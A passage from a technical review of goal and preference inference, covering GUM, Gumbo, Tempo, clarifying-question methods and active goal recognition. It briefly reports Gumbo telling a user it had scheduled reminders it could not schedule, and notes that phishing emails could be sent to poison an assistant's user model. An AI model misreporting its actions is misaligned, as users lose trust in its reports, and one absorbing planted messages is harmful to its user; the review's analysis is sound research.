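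Their program instead infers the person's values, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. Given data in which someone chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. She had taken the longer route to the café, which made sense if she was avoiding temptation. A version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts, because she had chosen them more often.

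Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about the same three trips, and 54% thought she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so it's unclear whether most people agree. What people already know about her makes a bigger difference. A group of 120 people who had seen her choose the café twice before rated temptation as the best explanation of a visit to the doughnut shop. People who didn't know her tastes or what she knew more often suggested that she liked that shop or hadn't realised there was a closer one.

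Delay can also look like indifference. Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching someone who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. An observer that assumes she is rational apart from random mistakes becomes very confident by the sixth day that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes it, the observer returns to roughly its starting estimate and treats all nine days as random behaviour. An observer that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

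An observer can predict a user's actions well without understanding her goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. An observer that thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time.

Uncertainty is less of a problem when the observer knows how uncertain the user is. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that uncertainty can even make the user's preferences easier to identify. Suppose a worker takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 20%. The observer can infer that getting wet bothers her four times as much as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. If forecasts were always certain, she would take it on wet days and leave it on dry ones however she weighed the two mistakes. But if she read yesterday's forecast by mistake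 and the observer doesn't know, it will misjudge how much she minds the rain.

The user's beliefs about the observer also matter. Gong and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that people who give a robot feedback may misunderstand how its world works. If a worker doesn't know that a delivery robot skids on wet floors, she may scold it for crossing one slowly, and the robot may infer that she cares more about speed than about breakages.

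Sometimes the observer's model of the world is wrong. In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, Pereira (2020) notes that most recognisers are designed as if their model were complete and correct. He adapted the landmark method to models that mark some requirements and effects of actions as only possible, so the observer doesn't have to treat uncertain ones as definitely present or absent.

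### Unseen and misread actions

Observers can miss events or record ones that never happened. Masters and Vered complain that researchers use "noise" to mean both false records and inefficient behaviour, so a method that handles one can appear to handle both.

If the corridor sensor is broken and the assistant next sees the worker near the kitchen, a cost-based observer can fill the gap with the most efficient route. But if the sensor mistakes a passing cleaner for the worker, the observer has to find a route through a place she never visited. A false reading like this on the left would reduce the probability that she is going home from a third to 0.01.

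Some systems record only the results of actions. If a light is on in the printer room, it shows that someone switched it on, but not who or whether they meant to. Masters and Vered note that when outcomes depend partly on chance, an observer that sees only results can't tell whether the user caused them deliberately.

An observer can make an unnoticed assumption about what the user wants when it interprets an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of the pilot's values, although he may not have chosen to hit back. The observer can also overestimate what the user is able to do. If a worker never takes the short cut through the archive because her badge doesn't open the door, an assistant that doesn't know this may conclude that she dislikes the archive.

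### Several goals, changing goals and unlisted goals

Adding "coffee and pages" to the list of possible goals isn't enough if the worker has to get them in a particular order. Masters and Vered point out that a combined goal doesn't specify the order.

A change of goal can mislead an observer who keeps counting evidence from before the change. Suppose the worker sets off for the printer, but at the end of the left-hand corridor she gets a call saying that her child is ill, and she turns round to go home. Each part of her walk is efficient for the goal she had at the time, but no single goal makes the whole walk efficient. The rationality measure therefore falls, and the assistant mistakes her change of goal for erratic behaviour.

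The assistant can remedy this by allowing for the possibility that she has changed her mind. If it assumes a 10% chance that she has switched to one of the other two goals since its last observation, the exit's probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.06 before she turns round. The exit then needs less new evidence to become the most likely goal. Baker and colleagues explored changing goals in 2005, but Masters and Vered found no other researchers whose models explicitly handled them. This gap is unfortunate because Treger and Kaminka report that Baker and colleagues' initial model didn't match people's judgements, while later versions that allowed for changing goals and subgoals did.

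A change of direction doesn't always mean a change of goal. The worker may still want the printer but turn round because a delivery is blocking the corridor. An observer that assumes only the worker can change her surroundings can't account for the blocked corridor.

A user may also appear irrational because her true goal isn't on the list. If the listed goals are eggs, potatoes and soup, a cook who heats the oven seems to be wasting effort, but she most likely wants to bake something. The rationality measure can't distinguish her from a confused cook. The repaired formula would at least make the assistant less sure of the listed goals, which is better than acting confidently on the wrong one.

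People seem to use efficiency as a clue to a goal they hadn't considered. Treger and Kaminka describe earlier work by Elisheva Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which people saw something move directly towards a place and concluded that this place was its goal, even though it wasn't among the goals they knew about. An assistant could draw the same kind of conclusion if the worker walked briskly and directly to an empty meeting room.

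### Users who know they are watched

Most goal recognition research assumes the keyhole case, in which the person being observed is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. But a user who dislikes being watched may make an extra effort to avoid it. Suppose the worker takes the right-hand corridor to the printer because there is a camera in the left-hand one. The assistant counts only paces, so it gives the exit a probability of 0.61 and the printer 0.07. Her route is efficient by her own standards, but the assistant's calculation leaves out her wish to avoid the camera.

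A friendly user can be just as misleading. If she notices that the assistant switches on the coffee machine when she turns left, she may turn left to start the machine and then go to the printer while the water heats.

Masters and Sardina suggest that low confidence could serve as a warning of deception. This would catch someone who wanders to hide her destination, but not someone who walks efficiently towards a false one, because her rationality measure stays at 1 until she turns away. Deceiving an observer that suspects deception had also received little attention. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no method that used goal recognition to do this.

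### Signs of trouble and whether asking would help

Asking a question can correct many of these failures, because the user's answer doesn't depend on how efficiently she walks. Asking helps less when she is mistaken, undecided between two things or unwilling to say.

| Assumption | Sign that it is broken | Could a question repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| The user is efficient | Her actions are wasteful for every candidate goal, or the leading goal keeps changing | Yes, she can name the goal |
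| Her habits don't affect her route | She regularly prefers one of several equally good routes | Yes, but past journeys may make it unnecessary |
| She knows the relevant facts | She heads for something that has closed or moved | Usually, because she can name what she expected to find |
| She does what she most values | She sets out for one thing and settles for another, or goes out of her way to avoid a temptation | Partly, since her answer may depend on how close the temptation is |
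| The observer's model is correct | Many users appear to make the same mistake | It can reveal this user's goal, but someone still has to correct the model |
| The record of her actions is complete and accurate | She appears somewhere without having travelled there, or seems to be in two places | It can reveal the goal, but someone still has to repair the sensor |
| She has one goal | Steps towards different goals alternate | Yes, if she can give more than one answer |
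| Her goal doesn't change | She moves efficiently one way, then efficiently another | Yes, until she changes her mind again |
| Her goal is on the list | She moves directly towards something that no listed goal requires | Yes, if she can answer in her own words |
| Being watched makes no difference | Her behaviour changes when she learns about the observer | Yes if she is cooperative, but otherwise she may refuse or lie |

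## Inferring goals from what people do on their computers

A computer can record its user's actions far more completely than a corridor sensor can, but the record doesn't establish why she took them, and it leaves out whatever she does away from the computer.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

*The Lumiere Project* (1998), by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues at Microsoft, describes an early attempt to use such records to help users of office software. Its Bayesian models inferred what a user needed from her background, actions and queries, so they combined keyhole evidence with intended evidence. They also allowed her goals to change over time.

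An invented example shows how the three kinds of evidence combine. Suppose a worker opens one menu after another without choosing anything. If one user in ten needs help at any moment, and users who need help search the menus this way six times as often as users who don't, the probability that she needs help rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If she is a beginner, and three in ten beginners need help at any moment, the same behavior raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.72. A query about turning the page sideways would also show what she is looking for, which her menu searching does not.

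Lumière's prototypes were the basis for the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, an animated character that offered help. Its best-known form was a paperclip called Clippit, or Clippy. Microsoft included the Assistant in Office for Windows up to the 2003 version, and it attracted much criticism and parody. That reaction is only weak evidence against Lumière's way of inferring goals, because an assistant can annoy people by its manner or timing even when it guesses correctly, and a product based on a prototype needn't keep all of the prototype's methods.

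### From screenshots to statements about the user

Twenty-seven years later, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues returned to the problem with language models in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025). Their general user model, or GUM, is a collection of plain English statements about one user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. While the first author was writing the paper, his GUM included the statements that he was working on the section about GUMs (0.8) and that he was struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5).

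First, a program takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks. A model that accepts images as well as text turns the screenshots into a written record of what was on the screen and what the user did. Another program copies the text of notifications.

A language model then runs a privacy check on the record. It identifies what kind of information the record contains, whom it concerns and who would receive it, and compares this with what the GUM already holds about the user's habits. If a professor who has never shared financial details with anyone at work enters her banking password, the check should block that record.

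For each record that passes, a language model describes what the user seems to be doing, then writes a statement based on that description and assigns it a confidence. When the screen shows a wedding invitation, for example, the model assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the statement that the user is invited to a wedding and 0.4 to the guess that he needs to buy or rent a suit.

The system then searches for older statements on the same subject, and the language model revises them using the new one. In one example, the GUM contained the statement that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. A new statement, also at 6, was that he had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement was that ice cream recipes regularly distracted him, with a confidence of 10. It is odd that the model was more confident of this statement,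 since it goes beyond either of the earlier ones.

An observer of this kind doesn't need a list of candidate goals. If the worker has arranged by email to see a colleague, a GUM can include that goal even though no designer thought of it. However, its confidences aren't posteriors. The confidences of rival explanations need not add up to one, and nobody can inspect the priors and likelihoods behind them.

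Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant called Gumbo, which uses a GUM to offer help before the user asks for it. For each new statement, a language model proposes five suggestions and estimates how likely each is to be useful. Gumbo shows a suggestion only if the expected benefit justifies the interruption, and shows at most one a minute. It also tries to carry out suggestions that have no irreversible effects, so it might look for a shop that rents suits but wouldn't order a suit.

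### How accurate the statements were

In a test of these statements, 18 people each let a GUM read their last 200 emails, then judged the accuracy of a sample of statements from it and from two simpler versions. They rated 76% of the full system's statements accurate, including every one with the highest confidence. They also rated 74% accurate from a version that never looked up or revised earlier statements, but the difference between the two is too small to be reliable.

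The full system's advantage was that its confidence in each statement better matched whether the statement was accurate. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the truth, counting an accurate statement as 1 and an inaccurate one as 0. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that revised its statements without searching for relevant older ones.

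Shaikh and colleagues call the GUM well calibrated, but its Brier score is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18 without distinguishing good guesses from bad ones.

In a second test, closer to ordinary use, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, with no suggestions on the first day. They accepted 79% of the statements they judged, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a program would get by answering 0.5 every time. The researchers attributed the errors to confidences that were too low.

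Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a moving plan that accounted for her roommate, their budget and their move-in date, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but poorly executed. Gumbo told one user that it had scheduled reminders, though it couldn't schedule them. It also suggested things that people were already doing or had just finished.

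The five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and most of the email group came from a university. The results may not hold for people who are less used to AI or less inclined to trust the researchers.

### Tasks, motives and life goals

Three systems published in 2026 try to recover different things from records of computer use. One, described in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs the user's tasks. It compares the screenshots before and after each click or keystroke to find what changed, then groups the changes into short activities. It assigns each activity to a task partly by matching recurring names, such as file names or web addresses, so it can recognise a task that the user resumes in another application. It then builds a tree of aims and steps for each task, including loops such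 as rebuilding a website until it passes a check. The tree resembles the plan structure that Schmidt and colleagues (1978) wanted plan recognition to produce, but the program needs no plan library.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to infer motives. The program groups observations from the same day that conflict or form a pattern, even if they come from different applications. It writes an interpretation of each group, then looks for patterns among the interpretations from different days. The researchers compared its output with a GUM's. One GUM statement was that a participant used a timer website during his work sessions. The new program inferred that he used productivity tools intending to work, but that they didn't always lead to work and he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

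Tempo, the system in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), infers goals that people may pursue for years. The user first answers 12 questions about her roles, routines, pressures and priorities. Tempo then groups what appears on her screen into actions, activities and finally life goals. She can inspect the evidence for each goal and rewrite, merge, move or delete entries, and her corrections constrain all later inferences.

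| System | Evidence | How the researchers established the truth | How often the inference missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: tasks | 38 recorded work sessions, averaging 68 minutes | A language model compared the inferred tasks with a task label that the program hadn't seen | 2 of 38 sessions according to one judge, 4 according to another |
| Zhao and colleagues: motives | At least four days of screen activity from each of nine people | Each person rated statements about herself or himself | Average accuracy rating of 1.30 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.72 for GUM |
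| Sapkota and colleagues: life goals | A week of screen activity from each of 14 people, plus their answers | Each person rated the inferred goals before editing | 20% of goals rated 0 or lower for accuracy on the same scale |

These figures can't be used to rank the three systems, because only the first study checked its inferences against something other than the user's opinion of them. Each session in that study recorded someone doing a known task, which made the inferences easy to check but the situation less natural.

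To imitate multitasking, Jiang and colleagues cut up sessions from 2 to 15 tasks and shuffled the pieces. The program's count of the tasks was off by about half a task on average. This is a good result, but real users switch tasks for reasons that shuffling can't reproduce.

The program was less reliable about how people did their tasks. One language model judged 75% of its descriptions of individual steps accurate, and another judged 88% accurate. People corrected errors in 89% of the sessions. The first model judged 67% of the descriptions accurate for the parts where people were correcting errors, compared with 80% for work without detours. Inefficient behaviour is therefore still harder to describe accurately, even for an observer that can see the whole screen.

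Zhao and colleagues report that their interpretations were deeper than GUM's without being less accurate. The claim about depth is well supported. Participants rated whether each statement revealed something important about who they were, and the interpretations averaged 1.17, compared with −0.37 for GUM's statements. The claim about accuracy is doubtful. The interpretations had lower accuracy ratings, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). With nine participants, that isn't good evidence that there is no difference. An average rating also doesn't show how many of the interpretations were wrong.

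Inferring a user's motives made an assistant's proposals somewhat better. In a second study, 12 other people rated 140 proposed actions for tasks they were working on. Proposals based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for proposals based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

### Why a life goal is harder to read than a task

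Someone who compares house prices, looks up school districts and messages her partner about both is probably planning to move. Sapkota and colleagues point out that she may be trying to build a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a community where she no longer feels she belongs. Both goals could produce the same searches, so recording more searches may not show which one she has. This is the identifiability problem again, with two equally ordinary explanations.

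An observer can also usually check a guess about a user's task within hours. If the guess is that the user is preparing a report, she will either send one or not. Nothing comparable on her screen at the end of a week shows whether she is building a career or putting off a decision to leave it. A short record can also be unrepresentative. One participant in Zhao and colleagues' study objected that several statements described her as she was during spring break, when the program was collecting its observations.

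Much of the evidence for people's long-term goals never appears on their computers. Tempo's users said relationships and health were central to their goals, but the system's inferences leaned towards work. One user said the system would need to know about his life before he owned the laptop.

The observer may also misjudge whether a conflict between two activities is a problem. From one man's records, Zhao and colleagues' program inferred that cooking with friends was in tension with his research and that this was bad for him. He agreed that there was a tension but didn't think it was a problem. The records could show that cooking took time from research, but not that he should have spent the time differently.

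Asking a few questions before watching helped with some of this. Sapkota and colleagues also ran Tempo without the 12 answers. Users rated almost the same share of inferred goals as accurate, 79% without the answers and 80% with them. But the share they said reflected their priorities, and not merely what they happened to do, rose from 73% to 87% with the answers. The answers seem to have helped Tempo identify which of several true descriptions mattered to the person.

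Users' answers also sometimes misled Tempo. One user had to point out that she was not moving into a software engineering career, and another thought Tempo relied too much on his answers when interpreting mundane actions.

Users can correct such mistakes, but their agreement doesn't guarantee that a statement is accurate. Several accepted Tempo's statements without looking at the evidence because they found them validating. Sapkota and colleagues compare this with the Barnum effect, in which people believe that vague personality descriptions are uniquely true of them. Correcting a statement can also be hard. One user could tell that an inferred goal was wrong but didn't know the right one, and wanted Tempo to offer alternatives.

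### Privacy and consent

Everyone agreed to have their screens observed by GUM, Tempo or Zhao and colleagues' program, but under different arrangements. Shaikh and colleagues ran GUM's models on servers that only their team could use. Even so, one participant told them, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Tempo's users allowed Google's Gemini to process their screenshots, under a university agreement that barred the use of their data for training. They could exclude applications and websites or pause the recording, and the researchers deleted the data from their computers at the end.

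Automatic filters reduce what such systems keep, but they make mistakes. In the email study, participants flagged 7 of 180 GUM statements as privacy violations. One participant was surprised to see friends named. Another found statements based on a phishing email, which the GUM had treated as evidence of her interests.

In the Gumbo trial, the filter let through inferences on sensitive topics because the user had discussed them with other people. He objected that the standard should be stricter than his behaviour implied. Privacy rules learned by observation can be too loose, since telling a friend something isn't permission to store it in a user model. A user also can't consent on behalf of a friend whose messages appear on their screen.

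People can forget that a system is observing them, so consent given on the first day may mean little by the fifth, and a pause button is then of little use. Some of Gumbo's users occasionally forgot that it was running, and one of Tempo's users forgot entirely and asked about its privacy protections only afterwards.

Users who remembered they were being recorded sometimes behaved differently. One worked harder than usual during the Tempo study, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. Goals inferred from such a week may reflect how the user wants to be seen rather than what they usually try to do.

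The finished model also needs protection. A screenshot shows one moment, but Tempo's output combines a week of behaviour with an interpretation of the motives behind it, so Sapkota and colleagues recommend guarding it as carefully as a password. A phishing email altered a GUM by accident, so an attacker could deliberately send messages to change an assistant's model of its user. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that the system could ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character.

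Commercial chatbots can learn about a user without watching her screen. Zhao and colleagues cite ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on her interactions with the chatbot. They note that this narrows what a system can learn, but it also limits what the system can expose. The record of those interactions still contains more than she meant to communicate. A student who asks for help with an overdue assignment intends the chatbot to understand her request. If it also infers that she habitually leaves work until the last minute, it is using her words as keyhole evidence.

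One of Gumbo's users thought it should ask about its less confident guesses. It had based a suggestion on an assumption about how well she knew PowerPoint. The suggestion was useful, but she said she would have been happier if Gumbo had checked with her first.

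## Choosing a question, and other ways to draw out evidence

Researchers usually compare the questions an assistant could ask by their information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user's goal. For example, "Are you going to the printer?" and "Are you leaving?" are equally short, but once the worker has turned left, the first has almost ten times the information gain of the second. The same measure applies to other ways the assistant could get evidence, such as moving a camera.

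### Measuring what a question is expected to reveal

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ P(G) log₂ P(G)

The sum runs over the candidate goals, and the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all the goals are equally likely. Before the worker left her desk, her three possible goals were equally likely, so the entropy was 1.58 bits. After she turned left, the printer had a probability of 0.63, the kitchen 0.36 and the exit 0.013. The entropy was then 1.03 bits, so the assistant gained 0.55 bits of information by watching her turn.

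To find the information gain of a question, the observer works out the entropy that each answer would leave, averages these values according to how likely the answers are, and subtracts the average from the present entropy:

Gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the worker answers truthfully and is going to one of the three places. If asked "Are you going to the printer?", she will say yes with probability 0.63, and that answer leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise she will say no, which leaves the kitchen at 0.97 and the exit at 0.03, with an entropy of 0.22 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.37 × 0.22, or 0.08 bits, so the expected gain from asking is 0.95 bits.

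| Question | Entropy after "yes" | Entropy after "no" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are you going to the printer? | 0 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Are you going to the kitchen? | 0 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Are you leaving? | 0 | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Asking "Are you leaving?" gains little information because the assistant is already almost certain she will say no. Asking "Printer, kitchen or exit?" would gain the full 1.03 bits, but she would have to listen to a longer question for an extra 0.08 bits.

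Information gain is an average over possible answers, so a particular answer can leave the observer less certain. If the printer had a probability of 0.9 and the other two goals 0.05 each, a "no" to the printer question would raise the entropy from 0.57 bits to 1 bit. Information gain also doesn't depend on what the observer would do with the answer, so a useless question can score highly.

Choosing the question that is best on its own can also be short-sighted. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with little value by itself can be worth asking if the answer makes a later question more useful. For example, asking a visitor which language he prefers tells a receptionist nothing about where he is going, but he may not understand her next question unless it is in that language.

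### Asking about part of a plan

An observer inferring a user's whole plan may have thousands of explanations to choose between. Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Sequential Plan Recognition* using VirtualLabs, a program in which chemistry students run simulated experiments. In one exercise, students have four substances and must find out which of them react. Most students mix the substances in pairs, while others pour all four into one flask. A student who has mixed the first two could be following either strategy or just trying something out.

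The researchers used PHATT, the library-based recogniser, to list every set of plans that could explain what a student had done. On average, there were 19 such explanations after three actions and 11,759 after seven.

Mirsky and colleagues have the observer ask whether the student is following one particular plan. The same plan can appear in many explanations, so either answer can remove a large number of them. If the observer asked instead whether one complete explanation was right, a "no" would rule out only one of thousands. Asking the student to describe her whole plan would take a long time, and she might make mistakes.

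Choosing a question is harder when a plan is unfinished. Suppose an office worker has sent a document to the printer and filled the kettle, and the assistant asks, "Are you preparing for a meeting and printing pages for it?"

| Explanation | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| She is preparing for a meeting. The document is for the meeting and the tea is for herself. | Keep | Remove |
| She is preparing for a meeting. The tea is for the guests, the document is private, and she may or may not print pages for the meeting later. | Keep | Keep |
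| She is preparing for a meeting. The tea is for the guests, the document is private, and she will show slides instead of printing pages. | Remove | Keep |
| There is no meeting, and both the tea and the document are for herself. | Remove | Keep |

After a "yes", a simple rule could wrongly remove the second explanation because its meeting plan doesn't yet include any printing. She may still be going to print the pages for the meeting, in which case the explanation is correct so far. Mirsky and colleagues therefore keep an explanation after a "yes" if one of its plans could still develop into a version of the plan in the question. After a "no", they remove an explanation only if it already contains that plan, with or without further detail. They prove that these rules never remove an explanation that could still turn out to be correct, provided the answers are right.

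Their best method chooses the next question by calculating the information gain of asking about each plan. Using 35 records of real students and 100 simulated cases, they compared it with two methods based on probability alone and with picking a plan at random. The table shows how many questions each method needed, after seven observed actions, to reach the point where no further question could rule anything out.

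| How the observer chose the plan to ask about | Student records | Simulated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Highest information gain | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Most probable plan | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| A plan from the most probable explanation | 21.6 | 19.9 |
| At random | 27.8 | 28.7 |

Choosing questions by information gain clearly beat asking at random, but on the student records it saved less than one question compared with asking about the most probable plan. Its advantage was more reliable over the first five questions, which matter most because few users would put up with 18.

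No method could have reduced the number of questions by much. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set of possible explanations, so singling out one of 11,759 equally likely explanations takes about 14 questions. An assistant that needs to know only the goal, or only the next step, can stop much sooner. Asking earlier would also help, since singling out the explanation after three actions took an average of 7.6 questions.

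For the student records, the process usually ended with a single explanation. In the simulated cases, about 30% of the explanations remained because no question about a plan could tell them apart. Those cases started with only about 25 explanations, so using 18 questions to remove about 17 of them was inefficient.

Chemistry experts had marked the correct explanation in each record, and the researchers used those marks as the answers instead of interrupting students. The experiment therefore shows how quickly correct answers would narrow down the explanations, but not whether a student could recognise her half-formed plan in the observer's description of it.

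### Questions written by language models

In an ordinary conversation, nobody has listed the possible goals, questions or answers, but a language model can generate all three. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *BED-LLM* and tested it mainly on Twenty Questions, the game in which one player works out what the other is thinking of.

On each turn, a language model suggests many things the other player could be thinking of. The program discards any that conflict with earlier answers, which is necessary because even GPT-4o often suggested such things. It treats the remaining candidates as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions that would split them into roughly equal groups, and estimates how someone thinking of each candidate would answer. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's information gain and asks the one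 with the highest.

It uses a second formula for information gain, which is mathematically equivalent to the first:

Gain = H(answer) − average over the candidates of H(answer, given the candidate)

The first term is the observer's uncertainty about what the answer will be. The second is how uncertain the observer would still be about the answer if it knew which candidate was right. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the difference with made-up values for a game in which the observer already knows that the solution is a man born in the twentieth century.

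| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the observer knew who he was | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The observer couldn't predict the answer to the question about metal even if it knew who the man was, so the answer would reveal almost nothing about his identity. An assistant would have the same problem if it asked the worker whether she was having a good morning.

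This method raised the win rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask questions, and it never lowered it. But Twenty Questions suits the method unusually well, because the only aim is to identify something and the other player has a definite answer in mind. A user who asks for help with a report may not have decided what she wants from it.

The estimates also depend on how the model simulates the user's replies. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that has a language model play the user under each hypothesis. In one test, the prompt calls for a "brilliant laconic user" who puts as much information as possible into one sentence. Many real users give vaguer replies, so such forecasts may overstate how useful questions are.

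*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) chooses questions without listing the user's possible goals. It gives the same request to several different language models, groups their responses by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If someone asks for coffee shop recommendations, and half the models suggest quiet places to work while the other half suggest places with good cakes, the entropy is one bit. A language model then writes several clarifying questions, each about a different missing detail, and the program adds a simulated reply to each. The other models respond again after seeing each reply, and the program keeps the question that reduces entropy the most. This process is used only to prepare training examples. The finished system is a single model that has learned from them when to ask and what to ask.

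Agreement between models is an imperfect sign that a request is clear. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes agree when essential information is missing, and sometimes disagree about a request they could reasonably answer as it stands. They therefore have another model judge the request itself, and a further one settle any conflict between the two signals. Each question's score also depends on a single simulated reply, so a question could win because that reply happened to be helpful, even if most users would have said something less useful.

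### Training a model to ask on an agent's behalf

A misunderstanding can do more damage when an AI system acts for the user, for example by changing an order or a flight. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of such a system. Each time the system uses a software tool, the clarifier reads the conversation and the tool's output, then either asks one question or does nothing.

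The researchers trained it on simulated shop customers whose true goals they had in writing. The clarifier's reward for a question was:

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

Here *P* is the probability the model gives to the written description of the goal, and *L* is the number of tokens in that description. The reward is positive if the answer makes the true goal seem more likely, and doing nothing earns zero. By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets measures how much more likely the answer is from a user with this goal than from users in general. A question therefore earns a high reward when users with other goals would have answered it differently.

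In one example, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic trainers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. She has already said she wants the grey leather pair, so asking her to confirm this gets a yes and a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay gets the gift card number and a reward of 0.65, meaning each token of the written goal became almost twice as likely on average.

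The first simulated users were too helpful. Whenever the clarifier asked whether they had anything else to add, they revealed another part of their goal, so it learned to keep asking that. Deng and colleagues then trained the clarifier with stricter simulated users, who replied to vague questions with "No, that's all" or asked it to be more specific. It learned to ask more precise questions, although many real customers would probably give a helpful answer to the vague one.

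The researchers trained the clarifier on 500 records of shop tasks. They tested it on 115 other shop tasks and on 50 airline tasks, a type it hadn't seen before. The table gives the averages for five AI systems that carried out the tasks.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Overall | Questions per task | Total steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 0 | 24.6 |
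| Larger untrained model | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 2.6 | 25.6 |
| Trained model | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 | 24.9 |

The trained clarifier raised the overall success rate by 3.7 points and added 0.3 steps. (The separate results for the five systems average 27.0%, so the true gain seems to be nearer 3.4 points.) The untrained model asked twice as many questions and made the results slightly worse. Most of the trained clarifier's gain comes from the airline tasks, where a single task changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

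Unclear goals also weren't the main reason for failure, at least for one of the five systems. That system completed 15.4% of tasks without asking questions and 17.8% with the trained clarifier. It still completed only 18% when the simulated user explained everything at the start, so better questions could hardly have helped it further.

The choice of reward seemed to matter, and a question can evidently read well without getting a helpful answer. When the researchers trained another version of the clarifier to ask questions that a language model judged to be good, the same system completed only 8% of the airline tasks, compared with 17.3% with the clarifier trained on information gain and 14.3% without any questions.

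Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. The success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the system doing the task.

Some questions came too late. One customer wanted to upgrade his seat for up to $600 but didn't say whether that limit applied to the upgrade or the whole fare. The clarifier asked him which he meant only after the system had bought the upgrade.

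### Moving to get a better view

An observer can sometimes get the answer to a question without asking it. A sensor on the printer room door would show the assistant whether the worker goes in, giving the same 0.95 bits as asking "Are you going to the printer?" The sensor wouldn't interrupt her, but the assistant would have to wait until she reached the door or had clearly gone somewhere else. A sensor next to her desk would give no information about where she is going, because she passes it on the way to every destination.

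In active goal recognition, an observer chooses where to look in order to infer someone's goal. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, studied an observer that moves around a simulated grid, trying to work out which of three places a walker is heading for. The observer can see only a small area in front of it, so it keeps a probability for every combination of the walker's goal and location. After each step, it predicts where a walker with each goal would have gone next. If it looks at a place and sees nobody, it lowers the probability of every combination that places the walker there.

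To decide where to move, the observer needs a measure of how much it knows about the goal. Zhang and colleagues mainly use the sum of the squared goal probabilities instead of entropy. This sum is the probability that the observer expects, on average, to have assigned to the true goal. It is 0.33 before the worker in the corridor turns left and 0.52 afterwards, and it would be 1 if the assistant were certain of her goal.

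They compared four observers. Two used an ordinary recogniser that ignored occasions when they saw nobody. The other two kept the full set of probabilities. One of these headed for the walker's most likely location, and the other simulated the results several moves ahead. The table shows how often the true goal had a probability above a half when the walker reached it.

| Observer | Small grid, walker starts close | Small grid, walker starts far away | Large grid, walker starts close | Large grid, walker starts far away |
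|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the walker, then follows | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the most likely location | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Simulates moves ahead | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

Learning from where the walker doesn't appear helps a great deal. Given the same observations, the recogniser that also learned from seeing nobody did better in every setting. Simulating future moves helped less than one might expect. On the large grid, the program could look only about four steps ahead, often too few to find the walker, so the simpler rule worked better.

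These observers had an advantage over a robot in an office because the walkers didn't notice them or change course. If a robot followed a worker down a corridor, she might stop to ask why, or take another route to avoid it.

### Prompting a revealing action

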